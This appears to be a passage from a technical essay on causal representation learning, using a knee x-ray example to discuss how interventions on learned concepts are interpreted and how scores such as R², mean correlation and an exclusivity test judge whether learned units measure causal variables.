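*CIDER-FM* (2026) also uses the tunnel data, to predict a light sensor's reading under an intervention on the red light with the polariser angles hidden. This is a useful test of causal prediction, but the model receives the light settings as inputs and doesn't have to discover them in an image.

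The failures occurred even though conditions were unusually good. The causal relations among the five settings existed only in software, so the researchers could change one mechanism and be certain that the other four stayed the same. The experiment could therefore test assumptions about the mixing function, but not whether real causes behave like a structural causal model with separate mechanisms. A hospital would also have to assume that they do, and it could not look up what a treatment changed.

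## Matching interventions to real actions

In the earlier two-variable example, the same treatment was a soft intervention on spurs and a perfect intervention on a different variable, spurs minus half the narrowing. The x-rays fitted both descriptions. On the real-actions view, this kind of ambiguity affects every causal claim about a concept, however the hospital obtained the concept. In practice, surgeons operate, doctors prescribe drugs and patients lose weight; nobody performs do(J = 0) itself. Until someone says which of these actions count as do(J = 0), no experiment can show that the claim "pain would fall under do(J = 0)" is wrong.

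One might answer that causal modelling already has a definition of an intervention, and that the hospital only needs to apply it.

### Causes and interventions defined by each other

The most detailed definition comes from the philosopher James Woodward. As Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, presents it, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold the remaining variables fixed. An intervention on X with respect to Y must meet four conditions. Let X be narrowing and Y be pain, and imagine an injection that regrows cartilage:

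- The injection changes the narrowing.
- It takes over completely, so that among treated patients narrowing no longer depends on age or anything else that used to affect it.
- It affects pain only through narrowing. An injection that also contains a painkiller would fail here.
- It is statistically independent of any cause of pain that bypasses narrowing. If doctors give it mainly to younger patients, and age affects pain in other ways, it fails.

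Cause and intervention are therefore defined in terms of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, written by Woodward, explains why this circularity might be less serious than it looks. Pearl's definition requires an intervention to leave every other mechanism intact, apparently including the one that leads from narrowing to pain. We would then need to know how narrowing affects pain before we could recognise an experiment meant to find that out. Woodward's conditions concern the injection's effect on narrowing and its other possible routes to pain, but not the effect of narrowing on pain, so we can use causal knowledge we already have to learn about that effect.

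Baumgartner accepts that the definitions are informative but argues that nobody could finish applying them. To establish that the injection changes narrowing, the hospital must show that some intervention on the injection would change narrowing. Whatever intervenes on the injection must be a cause of it, and showing that requires a further intervention, and so on without end. The third condition starts another regress. To check that the injection has no separate route to pain, the hospital must block the route through narrowing with a second intervention, which also needs checking.

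The natural reply is that when a coin toss decides who gets the treatment in a randomised trial, the toss is an intervention on treatment. Baumgartner agrees, but thinks our confidence in this must come from some other idea of causation. For example, we might rely on the fact that the toss comes before the treatment, predicts it, and is unrelated to anything else that affects recovery. He concludes that experimenters should either treat causation as basic or define it without mentioning interventions.

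That seems right as a criticism of the definitions, though it shouldn't worry a hospital much, since causal knowledge has to start somewhere. The hospital's more practical problem is that the coin toss assigns patients to injections, not to joint-space widths. Randomisation makes the toss a good intervention on "received the injection", but whether the injection is an intervention on narrowing depends on what else it does inside the knee.

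### Total cholesterol

Later authors have often reused an example from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Suppose that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers know only about total cholesterol. Each type is either low or high, and the total is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The chance of heart disease is 80% if a drug produces a medium total through high LDL, and 10% if it does so through high HDL. The rate in the whole population is about 48%, so setting total cholesterol to medium can raise or lower the risk, depending on the drug. A randomised trial of one drug would find only one of these effects, and researchers could not tell from its data that another drug could have the opposite effect.

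The ambiguity doesn't matter if both routes lead to the same result. Spirtes and Scheines also describe a population in which the risk of heart disease at a medium total is 30% whether HDL or LDL is high, so the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is well defined. But in their example HDL also causes a second disease, and the effect of total cholesterol on that disease still depends on the route.

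The paper then considers what a search method could conclude from data on total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. These four variables allow twelve possible effects of one on another. In the first population, a method that assumes all manipulations are unambiguous gives a definite answer for six of them, always "no effect". A method that allows for ambiguity gives a definite answer for only two. One of the first method's six answers is that total cholesterol has no effect on the disease caused by HDL, which is false for any drug that changes total cholesterol by changing HDL.

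Jørgensen and colleagues use a version with continuous variables, which makes the size of the problem easier to see. LDL and HDL are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and heart disease (HD) is a score:

HD = 2·LDL − HDL + noise

Let total cholesterol be TC = LDL + HDL. Someone who fits the model TC → HD to observational data will find a slope of

Cov(TC, HD) / Var(TC) = (2 − 1) / (1 + 1) = 1/2

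and will predict that one more unit of total cholesterol adds half a point to the score. Now suppose a drug raises the total by one unit, with a fraction s of the increase in LDL and 1 − s in HDL. The score actually changes by

2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1

| How the drug adds one unit of total cholesterol | Change in heart-disease score |
|---|---|
| All LDL | +2 |
| Half LDL, half HDL | +1/2 |
| One third LDL, two thirds HDL | 0 |
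| All HDL | −1 |

A drug that raised LDL by 5 and lowered HDL by 4 would also raise the total by 1, and it would raise the score by 14. The fitted model already describes the observational data perfectly, so collecting more won't help. Reversing the arrow, so that heart disease causes total cholesterol, doesn't help either. That model predicts that raising the score by 1 raises the total by 1/6, but raising LDL by half a unit raises the score by 1 and the total by 1/2.

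### What connects a model to the world

To locate the mistake, Jørgensen and colleagues separate four things:

- The actions are what people can do, including doing nothing. Each action produces a distribution of low-level data, such as pixels.
- The representation consists of functions that compute higher-level variables from those data, as a concept extractor computes narrowing from an x-ray.
- The causal model has one variable for each part of the representation and must fit the observational data.
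- The interpretation is a rule that states, for each action, which interventions in the model it counts as. It may count as none.

A model is interventionally valid if it correctly predicts the result of every action that counts as one of its interventions. In symbols, for every action a and every intervention d in the model,

if a counts as d, then P_a(variables) = P_model(variables | d)

Two researchers can agree on the first three items and still disagree about whether the model is valid, for example if only one of them counts the LDL drug as an intervention on total cholesterol.

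Researchers usually leave the interpretation unstated, and a dialogue in the paper shows what can happen when they do. Sofia believes that A causes B. She tells Omar that if he sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar acts, and afterwards B is always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia objects that he has also intervened on A and asks him to try again. When he eventually finds an action that sets B to 5 without changing A's distribution, she says her prediction was correct.

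Sofia's objection follows the textbook definition, on which an intervention on B changes only the mechanism for B. But she can check this only by comparing the results with her model. In effect, she counts an action as do(B = 5) only if it produces the distribution her model predicts for do(B = 5). Jørgensen and colleagues call this the circular interpretation. It makes every model that fits the observational data interventionally valid, including the model in which B causes A.

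The total-cholesterol model passes this test too. Under the circular interpretation, a drug that adds equal amounts of LDL and HDL counts as an intervention on total cholesterol. A drug that adds only LDL counts as an intervention on total cholesterol and heart disease at once, because patients who take it have more heart disease than the model predicts at their cholesterol level. No experiment can refute the model, but only because this interpretation attributes an ordinary effect of LDL to interference by the experimenter.

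### Four reasonable rules

Sofia's mistake looks easy to avoid by choosing a better interpretation. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is harder than it looks. They propose four rules that an interpretation might be expected to follow:

1. If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action cannot count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
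3. Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
4. An action that creates dependencies the model's graph does not allow counts as no intervention at all.

For actions that change anything, the only interpretation that follows all four rules is the circular one.

Suppose an action counts as an intervention d. By rule 4, its results are compatible with the graph, so we can construct another intervention, b, that reproduces them, if necessary by replacing every mechanism in the model with one that fits the new data. Once we add b to the interventions under consideration, the action counts as b by rule 1 and still counts as d by rule 3. Rule 2 then requires b and d to have the same predicted results. Since b's predictions match the action's results, d's do too, and the action cannot count against the model.

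With the LDL drug, d would be "raise total cholesterol by one unit". The model predicts that this raises the heart-disease score by 1/2, but the actual rise is 2. The intervention b would be "raise total cholesterol by one unit and add another 1.5 to the heart-disease score", which matches the data perfectly. Rules 1 and 2 together mean that the drug must count as b, not d, so it no longer produces a failed prediction.

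Rule 1 seems to be the one to give up, because a model that allows interventions on all its variables at once will always contain an intervention that fits the results. This problem is easy to miss when we imagine a short list of simple interventions.

### Interpretations that let a model fail

Jørgensen and colleagues compare several interpretations that break at least one rule. The most useful three are in the table. (They also try dropping rule 4 alone, but any model with an arrow between every pair of variables then remains impossible to refute.)

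| Interpretation | When an action counts as a given intervention | Rules it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect only | The intervention is perfect, the action gives its targets the right distribution, and every other variable either still depends on its causes or, if it has none, is unchanged | 1 |
| Single-variable | The action gives the targets the right new mechanism, whatever it does to other variables | 2 |
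| Simplest action | The action qualifies under the single-variable rule, and no simpler action does | 1 and 2 |

The first two also keep rule 4. Under either of them, the LDL drug counts as raising total cholesterol by one unit. The model predicts that the score will rise by 1/2, but it rises by 2, so the model fails. Researchers can discover this without knowing about LDL, because they only have to measure total cholesterol and heart disease.

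These two interpretations are strict, however. Under the single-variable rule, one treatment that changes two mechanisms is usually enough to refute a model, even if the model is right about every other treatment. Fewer models are acceptable as the set of possible actions grows. Conversely, if every available diet added LDL and HDL in equal amounts, total cholesterol would be a good causal variable for heart disease.

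The simplest-action rule is meant to exclude actions that change too much. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine someone who wonders how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect their heart. A trial in which the smokers also took up vigorous exercise would not answer the question. But it would be absurd to require that smoking be the only change, since smokers also take breaks and carry lighters. It seems more sensible to use the trial in which people take up smoking in the most straightforward way.

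We then need a measure of simplicity, and the choice of measure can decide whether a model is valid. In one of their examples, a person can go to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two positions on the left carry a reward and one carries a penalty, so people who happen to be on the left get the reward two thirds of the time. If the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, which is to pick a left-hand position at random, then going left does give a two-thirds chance of a reward. If it is the one with the fewest steps, the person always goes to the nearest left-hand position, which carries the penalty, so going left never gives the reward.

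This rule is closest to how people ordinarily think about "changing one thing", but a hospital would have to justify its measure of simplicity. The cheapest treatment for a narrowed joint may not be the least invasive, and the two may affect pain differently. The measure also has to come from outside the model. If simplicity means changing few of the model's own mechanisms, the rule becomes circular again.

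### Recovered variables and new treatments

We still need an interpretation even with the theorems about recovering hidden variables. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a counterexample, translated here into knee variables. Suppose that narrowing and spurs each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that spurs equal half the narrowing plus independent noise. Three treatments are possible, but the hospital has x-rays from only two.

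| Treatment | Mean narrowing | Mean spurs | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | yes |
| First | −1 | −1/2 | yes |
| Second | 0 | −1 | yes |
| Third | −1 | −1 | no |

The first treatment reduces narrowing, which shrinks the spurs. The second treatment is a perfect intervention on spurs. With a linear mixing function, the theorem of Squires and colleagues applies, so the hospital can recover both variables and the causal arrow between them.

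The third treatment reduces narrowing and also acts on spurs directly. It counts as an intervention on narrowing under both the perfect-only and the single-variable interpretation, because narrowing has the right distribution and spurs still depend on it. The model therefore predicts mean spurs of −1/2, but the actual mean is −1, so the model is identified but not interventionally valid.

Someone who favours the recovery view could correctly object that the third treatment changes two mechanisms, so it was never an intervention on narrowing, and that the model's predictions for the first treatment are still correct. But the hospital wants to use the model for treatments it has not yet tried. It would have to know what the third treatment changes before it could decide which prediction to use, and it cannot learn this from X-rays from the first two treatments. Jørgensen and colleagues prove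 that if every possible action changes a single mechanism, the recovered model is valid under the single-variable interpretation, and so is any reordered or rescaled version of it. But this is an assumption about everything anyone might do to a knee, whereas the recovery theorems only make assumptions about the conditions in the data.

It also follows that no single representation is *the* causal one. Suppose that narrowing and spurs are independent, that pain equals their sum plus noise, and that some treatments fix both at once. Under the single-variable interpretation, such a treatment also counts as fixing narrowing alone, so the model wrongly predicts that spurs will still vary. If we replace the two variables with their sum, "joint damage", the new model is valid for every treatment of this kind. A less detailed concept can therefore support causal predictions that more detailed ones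 do not. Interventional validity doesn't make a concept useful, though, since a variable that always equals 0 is also valid.

### Who supplies the interpretation

Scientists routinely run informative experiments without writing down an interpretation. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this and suggest that protocols, background knowledge and conventions take its place. For example, any heart researcher would reject the smoking trial in which the smokers took up exercise. This is a good answer where a field has a long experimental tradition, but it is much weaker for a variable that an algorithm has just extracted from images, because no one has experience intervening on it. Jørgensen and colleagues add that a language model may now propose the experiment and judge the result while a human carries it out, and there is less reason to expect the two to share unwritten conventions.

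Artificial neural networks are an exception. Jørgensen and colleagues note that there seems to be no ambiguity about what it means to intervene on a neuron's activation. The network runs as a causal model whose graph the engineers know, so even the circular interpretation is harmless. This supports the network view for single units. But ambiguity can return when a user intervenes on a *concept*. The leaky unit that also registered a surgical pin had two values for "no narrowing", so the phrase was ambiguous for that network, just as "one more unit of total cholesterol" is ambiguous for a patient.

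Statisticians study a similar problem, called treatment versions, of when different ways of giving a treatment count as the same treatment. Jørgensen and colleagues cite work on it by VanderWeele and Hernán from 2013. No two cataract operations are identical, for instance, because the surgeon, equipment and time of day vary. One response is to accept an average over the versions that people actually use. If half the doctors in a trial raised total cholesterol through LDL and half through HDL, the average effect on the heart-disease score would be 1/2. In a hospital where 90% of doctors used LDL, it would be 1.7. Each average is correct for its own mix of versions, but a patient can't learn from either what to expect from a particular drug.

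Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, start from the actions and define the causal direction in terms of them. They choose a set of elementary actions, and X causes Y if each of these does one of two things:

- it changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or
- it leaves X alone and changes that relation.

Their example is a ball on a sloping track. A child chooses where to release the ball, and a sensor measures its speed at the bottom. An older child tends to release the ball higher up, which changes the starting positions but not how speed depends on them. Moving the sensor changes that dependence but not the starting positions. So position causes speed. Someone would have to make carefully matched changes to both the child's choices and the sensor to change the distribution of speeds without changing which positions go with which speeds.

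On this approach, the causal direction between two variables can depend on who is acting. Suppose that X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂, and we can measure only the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. People who can change X₁ and Y₁ will find that the X average causes the Y average, while people who can change X₂ and Y₂ will find the reverse. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that even causal direction is not a property of the system alone.

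A hospital might like this approach because a list of treatments is much easier to write down than a list of mechanisms. But Jørgensen and colleagues think its general form is too demanding, since it requires at least one action on every variable in the graph. A model of the knee that included age would fail this requirement because no one can change a patient's age, even though it might predict the effects of treatments very well. Someone also has to decide which actions are elementary, and that choice may be no more obvious than choosing a measure of simplicity.

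### Setting narrowing to "absent"

Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a picture of a dog snapping at a sausage. Most people would say that the dog is there because of the sausage, but retouching the picture to remove the sausage will not remove the dog. Whether the sausage is in the scene and whether it is in the picture nearly always go together, so we can usually treat them as one variable, but not once someone can change one without the other.

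The same applies to "what if this patient had no narrowing?" A user could edit the narrowing unit, retouch the x-ray so that the joint space looks normal, or have a surgeon replace the joint. Suppose the prediction head computes pain as 2 × narrowing + 3 × spurs, and the patient has both, so that the predicted pain is 5. Suppose also that the spurs unit relies slightly on the width of the joint space, because narrowing and spurs usually occurred together in training. The results might be as follows:

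| Action | Narrowing unit | Spurs unit | Predicted pain | The patient's own pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the unit and rerun the head | 0 | 1 | 3 | No change |
| Retouch the x-ray and rerun the network | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | No change |
| Replace the joint and take a new x-ray | 0 | 0 | 0 | Probably changes |

The narrowing unit ends up at 0 in all three cases, so someone who looked only at that unit would count each as setting narrowing to absent. The last row also depends on the optimistic assumption that the extractor can handle an x-ray of an artificial joint.

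Stating which edit the user made is enough for a claim about the network, but to make a claim about the patient, the hospital has to name a treatment. It might say that do(J = 0) stands for the cartilage injection, given to patients without an earlier knee injury, with pain measured six months later. A trial could then contradict the model. If pain fell much less than the model predicted, the hospital would be tempted to say, perhaps correctly, that the injection had irritated the joint and so was not a proper intervention on narrowing. To avoid repeating Sofia's mistake, the hospital would have to decide before the trial what evidence of irritation it would accept, other than the pain scores themselves.

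## Concepts good enough for one causal question

A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high still measures weight loss correctly. Similarly, the one-question view treats a learned concept, such as the narrowing unit, as a measurement of a causal variable that only has to be accurate in the ways the hospital's question requires.

### Measurements and estimands

Yao and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. They assume that there are some true causal variables and describe each learned unit as a function of one or more of them:

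Ẑⱼ = hⱼ(the causal variables that unit j measures)

They call this a measurement model. The recovery theorems fit the description because each specifies which causal variables a unit depends on and how much remains unknown about hⱼ.

An estimand is the quantity that researchers calculate from data to answer a causal question, such as a difference in pain between two groups of patients. Write g(Z) for the result with the true variables and g(Ẑ) for the result of the same calculation with the measurements in their place. The measurement model is causally valid for that estimand if

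g(Ẑ) = g(Z)

By this definition, a narrowing unit can't be causally valid in general. It can only be valid for a particular estimand.

### One unit in two roles

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether an exercise programme reduces pain. Patients with narrowed joints tend to avoid exercise and have more pain, so narrowing is a confounder. The hospital's narrowing unit comes from a recovery method, so nobody knows its scale. It happens to output 7 for a normal joint and 2 for a narrowed one.

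| Joint | Unit | Share of patients | Share who exercise | In pain, with exercise | In pain, without exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Narrowed | 2 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 60% |

Overall, 26% of the patients who exercise are in pain, compared with 54% of those who don't, a difference of 28 percentage points. Within each row the difference is only 10 points, which is the effect of the programme if there are no other confounders. The hospital can calculate this effect without knowing that 2 means "narrowed", because it only needs to compare patients with the same value.

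The general formula for a confounder W, a treatment T and an outcome Y is

E[Y | do(T = t)] = average over W of E[Y | W, T = t]

A one-to-one rescaling of W renames the groups of patients but leaves the same patients in each group, so the result stays the same.

This holds for the estimand, but it may not hold for a particular method of estimation. Yao and colleagues write that linear regression on the rescaled confounder also works, but in general that is true only if the rescaling is a straight line. For example, let W be a standard normal variable, and let each unit of W raise both T and Y by one unit. Let T have added noise of variance 1 and no effect on Y. A linear regression that adjusts for W correctly finds an effect of 0. If it adjusts for W³ instead, it finds an effect of 0.29, compared with 0.5 for no adjustment. W³ contains the same information as W, but the hospital would need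 a more flexible regression to use it.

Now suppose the hospital asks how much pain the narrowing itself causes, which makes narrowing the treatment. Let each millimetre of lost joint space add a = 0.5 points to a pain score. If the learned units equal α₁ × narrowing and α₂ × pain, the estimated effect is

a · α₂ / α₁

Patients can report their pain directly, so α₂ = 1. With α₁ = 4 the estimate is 0.125, and with α₁ = −4 it is −0.125, which would suggest that narrowing relieves pain. The images alone cannot determine α₁, so the hospital doesn't know the size or even the direction of the effect. If the rescaling is curved, the estimated slope also varies from patient to patient.

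Yao and colleagues conclude that estimating an average effect requires direct measurements of both the treatment and the outcome. The hospital therefore needs some labels to fix the scale, perhaps only as few as Fokkema and colleagues' matching method uses. Without a fixed scale, the hospital could still test whether narrowing has any effect on pain, or measure the strength of the influence by mutual information, which one-to-one rescalings do not change.

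A third role is that of an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. For example, some doctors recommend exercise more readily than others, and a patient may be assigned a doctor more or less at random. If the outcome depends linearly on the treatment T, with slope β, then for an instrument I

β = Cov(Y, I) / Cov(T, I)

If I is replaced by a one-to-one function of it, and the new instrument still correlates with the treatment, the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. An unknown scale therefore doesn't affect the ratio here either.

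### When concepts can stay mixed together

A confounder also doesn't need a unit of its own. Suppose narrowing and spurs each discourage exercise and cause pain. The earlier mixed layer, with units for joint space + spur and joint space − spur, failed the recovery condition, but its two units together determine both features. Adjusting for both units is therefore the same as adjusting for both features.

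The hospital must adjust for the whole block, though. Adjusting for the sum alone would group a patient with a 4 mm joint space and a 2 mm spur with one who has 3 mm of each, even though the second patient may be more likely to avoid exercise. The block must also leave out variables that would distort the comparison. If one of its units mixed narrowing with the patient's limp, adjusting for that unit would partly adjust for the outcome, pain, because pain causes limping.

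So a layer that fails the recovery view's standard can be good enough for adjustment. But it could not be used to find the effect of narrowing alone, because raising one unit while holding the other fixed changes both features.

### Misleading scores

Researchers usually use one of two scores to judge whether a layer has recovered the true variables. R² is the share of a variable's variation that the learned units predict. To compute the mean correlation coefficient, researchers pair each true variable with a different unit so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible, then average the absolute correlations.

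Both can mislead when the true variables influence one another. Suppose that spurs equal a × narrowing plus independent noise, and that a unit measures narrowing and nothing else. Yao and colleagues show that

R²(spurs) = R²(narrowing) × a²·Var(narrowing) / (a²·Var(narrowing) + Var(noise))

With a = 1, a narrowing variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, a perfect narrowing unit gets an R² of 0.91 for spurs. This does not show that the unit also encodes spurs. With a noise variance of 10, the same unit would get 0.09, because narrowing would then explain much less of the variation in spurs across patients' knees.

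The mean correlation has a different weakness, which Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, work out exactly. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and two units that each add ε times the other feature to their own, where ε is between 0 and 1. The mean correlation is then

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

The table uses ε = ½, so the units are narrowing + ½ × spurs and spurs + ½ × narrowing.

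| Correlation between narrowing and spurs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of the mixed units | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| R² from both units together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The units are equally mixed in every column, but the mean correlation rises almost to 1. Yao and colleagues write that such a mixture gets the highest possible score, though it only approaches that score as the features become perfectly correlated. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) explains that a score of exactly 1 would show that each unit matches one variable. But experiments produce scores like 0.97, which could come from a layer whose units each match one variable or from a layer whose units are mixed.

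Joshi and colleagues recommend R² when the true variables are correlated. This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but Joshi and colleagues calculate R² differently, using all the units together to predict each variable. The last row of the table shows why this version does not depend on the correlation. This R² measures whether the layer has kept the information and gives mixed and unmixed units the same score, so it is suitable for checking a block of confounders but not for checking whether a unit represents the variable it is named after.

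Large layers can also score well by chance. With n labelled examples and m random units, where m is much larger than the number of true variables, the mean correlation is at least roughly √(2·ln m / n). For example, a layer of 112 random units would score about 0.3 on 100 labelled x-rays.

Finding the correct causal graph also doesn't show that each unit represents a single variable. Yao and colleagues simulated 100 systems of three variables in which one of the three units mixed two of the variables. A standard method for finding causal graphs still recovered the right graph from these units in 77% of cases.

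These problems affect much of the evidence for the recovery view. Joshi and colleagues found 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning or nonlinear independent component analysis. The mean correlation was the most common score, used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine. Chen and colleagues adopted both for their benchmark, and *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) still uses both.

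### Testing for exclusive measurement

Yao and colleagues propose a score based on whether each unit exclusively measures its causal variable. The narrowing unit fails the test if its value still varies with spurs among patients with the same narrowing. A unit that measures only narrowing passes however strongly the two features correlate, while one that measures narrowing + ½ × spurs fails.

The general procedure has three steps:

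- Write down which causal variables each unit should depend on.
- For each unit and each causal variable, test whether the two are independent once we know all the other causal variables. If the test rejects independence, count the unit as depending on that variable.
- Count the disagreements between the expected and the observed dependences.

The total is the exclusivity score (they call it T-MEX), and lower is better. Even a perfect unit will sometimes get a score above 0, because statistical tests make mistakes. If each test has a false-alarm rate of α and detects real dependences with probability at least β, the expected score for a correct measurement model is at most

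α × (number of absent dependences) + (1 − β) × (number of present ones)

With α = 0.05, two absent dependences and tests that never miss a real one, this comes to 0.1.

They tested the score on a simulated adjustment problem. A hidden confounder affected both a treatment and an outcome, and the treatment's true effect on the outcome was 1. The confounder and the outcome also influenced two other hidden variables. These three hidden variables were observed only through a nonlinear mixture, from which a recovery method had to extract the confounder.

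Model A trained for 50,001 steps and Model B for 51. Model C's output was Model A's output plus 0.2 times the first of the other two hidden variables, minus 0.1 times the second. The results are averages over 50 simulated datasets of 4,096 observations each.

| Model | Exclusivity score | R² for the confounder | R² for the first other variable | R² for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
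| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C, corrupted | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Model A's score is about what chance alone would produce. Its R² values for the other variables, 0.75 and 0.80, are exactly what the simulation's equations imply for a perfect measurement of the confounder. Model C has lower values in both columns, so someone who judged purity by these R² values would prefer it to Model A.

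Yao and colleagues report that the exclusivity score closely followed the bias in the estimated treatment effect, while R² did not. If Model A's output is close to a linear function of the confounder, as its results suggest, the equations imply that adjusting for Model C's output gives an estimated effect of about 1.2, compared with 1.5 without adjustment. More than two fifths of the original bias therefore remains, even with an R² of 0.94 for the confounder.

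The score counts dependences without measuring their size. With enough data, a trace of spurs in the narrowing unit adds as much to the score as a large contribution, though it may barely change the answer. A score of 2 is therefore a reason to examine the bias more closely, but it doesn't show how large the bias is.

### Grooming ants

The second experiment used real data from 44 videos, each showing three ants. The experimenters had randomly exposed some of the ants to a treatment, and the question was whether it changed how often the ants groomed one another. Randomisation rules out confounding, but people had labelled grooming in only some of the videos. A classifier labelled the rest, so the learned concept here was the outcome, grooming.

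Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 classifiers on the same pretrained image network, varying the training settings and random seeds, and considered only those with more than 80% accuracy. They tested whether each classifier's output still depended on the treatment after accounting for whether the ants were really grooming. A classifier scored 0 if they detected no dependence and 1 if they did. On average, classifiers that scored 0 were more accurate and gave less biased estimates of the treatment effect. The difference in bias was statistically significant (p = 0.0047), but all the classifiers shared the same videos and image features, so their results were not independent.

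A made-up example shows why the dependence matters. Suppose the ants groom in 30% of frames with the treatment and 20% without it, a true effect of 10 percentage points, and every classifier detects 90% of real grooming.

| False alarms without treatment | False alarms with treatment | Estimated effect | Exclusivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8 points | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 15 points | 1 |

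In the second row, the classifier mistakes some visible sign of the treatment for grooming, much as an x-ray model in the hospital example might classify an injection mark as an improvement. The test is designed to catch this kind of error. But the first classifier also gives the wrong answer, even though its errors are unrelated to the treatment, because random errors make the two groups look more alike. A classifier that is 80% accurate on both kinds of frame would shrink the effect to 6 points. When the concept is the outcome, exclusivity is not enough for causal validity, and researchers also have to correct for ordinary mistakes.

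### Summaries that carry an effect

So far a measurement has had to preserve everything about a confounder, up to a change of scale. *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models* (Bing, Wahl and Runge, 2026) shows that preserving much less is often enough. Bing and Runge also worked on the light-tunnel test, where several recovery methods failed. One aim of the new approach is to make estimation simpler.

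Their models describe large variables such as a map of sea temperatures across the Pacific. Rainfall in West Africa may depend on that map only through one fact, whether the Pacific is in its El Niño or La Niña phase. Each variable therefore follows an equation of the form

Xⱼ := fⱼ(bⱼ(direct causes of Xⱼ), noise)

where bⱼ reduces the causes to a short summary and fⱼ turns the summary into an effect. Bing and colleagues call the summary a bottleneck, but unlike the units of a concept bottleneck model it needs no labels or names.

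The right summary depends on the effect of interest. In one simulation, the cause is a point on a plane. One effect depends only on the point's distance from the centre, and another depends only on which of the four quadrants it is in. The learned summaries divided the plane into rings for the first effect and into quadrants for the second. Moving the point around a ring would not change the first effect but could change the second, so no single summary of this size works for both.

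Bing and colleagues prove that observational data determine each summary up to a one-to-one transformation. They assume that researchers observe the large variables and know the causal graph, that noise is additive, and that the summary contains only what the mechanism uses. These assumptions explain why the result needs no data from interventions. Only the summaries are unknown here, whereas methods on the recovery view must find the variables and often the graph.

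When the large variable is an observed confounder, an analyst can adjust for a summary of either the part that influences the outcome or the part that influences the treatment. In linear models, adjusting for either summary removes the confounding, even though neither determines the full confounder. The outcome summary gives the most precise estimates in large samples, followed by the full confounder and then the treatment summary.

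Bing and colleagues also have a result for a treatment and an outcome that share an unobserved confounder. An instrument can help, but one that influences the treatment through only two numbers cannot identify the effects of all 50 treatment components, however much data there is. They therefore add a small pilot trial to 30,000 simulated observations and use the trial to learn the summary that links treatment and outcome. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated effects over ten runs.

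| Size of pilot trial | Pilot trial alone | Pilot trial and observations | Observations and the true summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 0.000012 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.079 | 0.000012 |
| 2,000 | 0.026 | 0.0049 | 0.000012 |

With 2,000 pilot samples, the combined method reduces the error by a factor of about five. It uses the pilot data only to estimate the two-number summary, which requires 96 parameters, while estimating every effect directly requires 2,500. With 100 samples, it can't learn the summary well and does much worse than the pilot trial alone.

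The assumption that a short summary carries the whole effect has to be almost exactly true. Bing and colleagues tested this for adjustment by letting the confounder influence the outcome slightly in a way the summary missed. The summary lost its advantage over the full confounder when this extra influence had between 0.00002% and 0.002% of the variance of the main influence. In one setting with an extra influence of 2%, the squared error was 0.92 with the summary and 0.00021 with the full confounder. They advise researchers to adjust for the full confounder unless they can justify the assumption. This gives the hospital a reason to prefer ten measured features of the knee to one summary, if it has enough patients.

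### Relying on the true variables

Calculating the exclusivity score requires measurements of the true causal variables, which the learned units were supposed to provide. These measurements are available in a simulation, but the hospital would have to measure narrowing, spurs and every other relevant feature in some group of patients. Yao and colleagues can reply that a modest validation set is enough, and that it doesn't have to come from a randomised trial. It can even be a biased selection of patients, as long as the units relate to the true variables in the same way as in other patients. This reply is reasonable for the ants, because people can label some frames and a classifier can label the others, but it helps less with a variable that nobody knows how to measure.

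Joshi and colleagues could not calculate the score for very small samples, and they recommend a sample size of at least about 500 for methods of this kind. They also found that the score doesn't detect missing variables. A layer with a unit that represents narrowing very well but no information about spurs can get a perfect score. That omission is harmless for some causal questions, but not when spurs are a confounder.

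The test also covers only the variables on the researchers' list. The earlier unit that registered both narrowing and a surgical pin would pass if the list contained only narrowing and spurs and the pin was unrelated to either. In addition, no test can show whether a unit responds separately to a variable that follows exactly from others on the list. In Joshi and colleagues' example of an electrical circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so it never varies among circuits with the same current and resistance. A severity grade that radiologists calculated from narrowing and spurs would cause the same problem.

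A measurement model also needs a way to judge whether its assumed causal variables are the right ones. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that any causal model of learned units can be rewritten as a measurement model by inventing one hidden variable behind each unit. They count the hidden model as true if it agrees with the results of randomised studies. But total cholesterol is a problem here too. Even if a unit measured it perfectly and exclusively, a trial of one drug could agree with the model and a trial of another could contradict it, because accurate measurement can't make an unsuitable variable suitable for a causal question.

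Finally, a hospital that checks its narrowing unit for one question has to check it again for the next. The more lenient standard also has limited use for concept layers, because their explanations are claims about what would happen if a concept changed. Each concept is therefore treated as the treatment, and the scale of a treatment has to be known.

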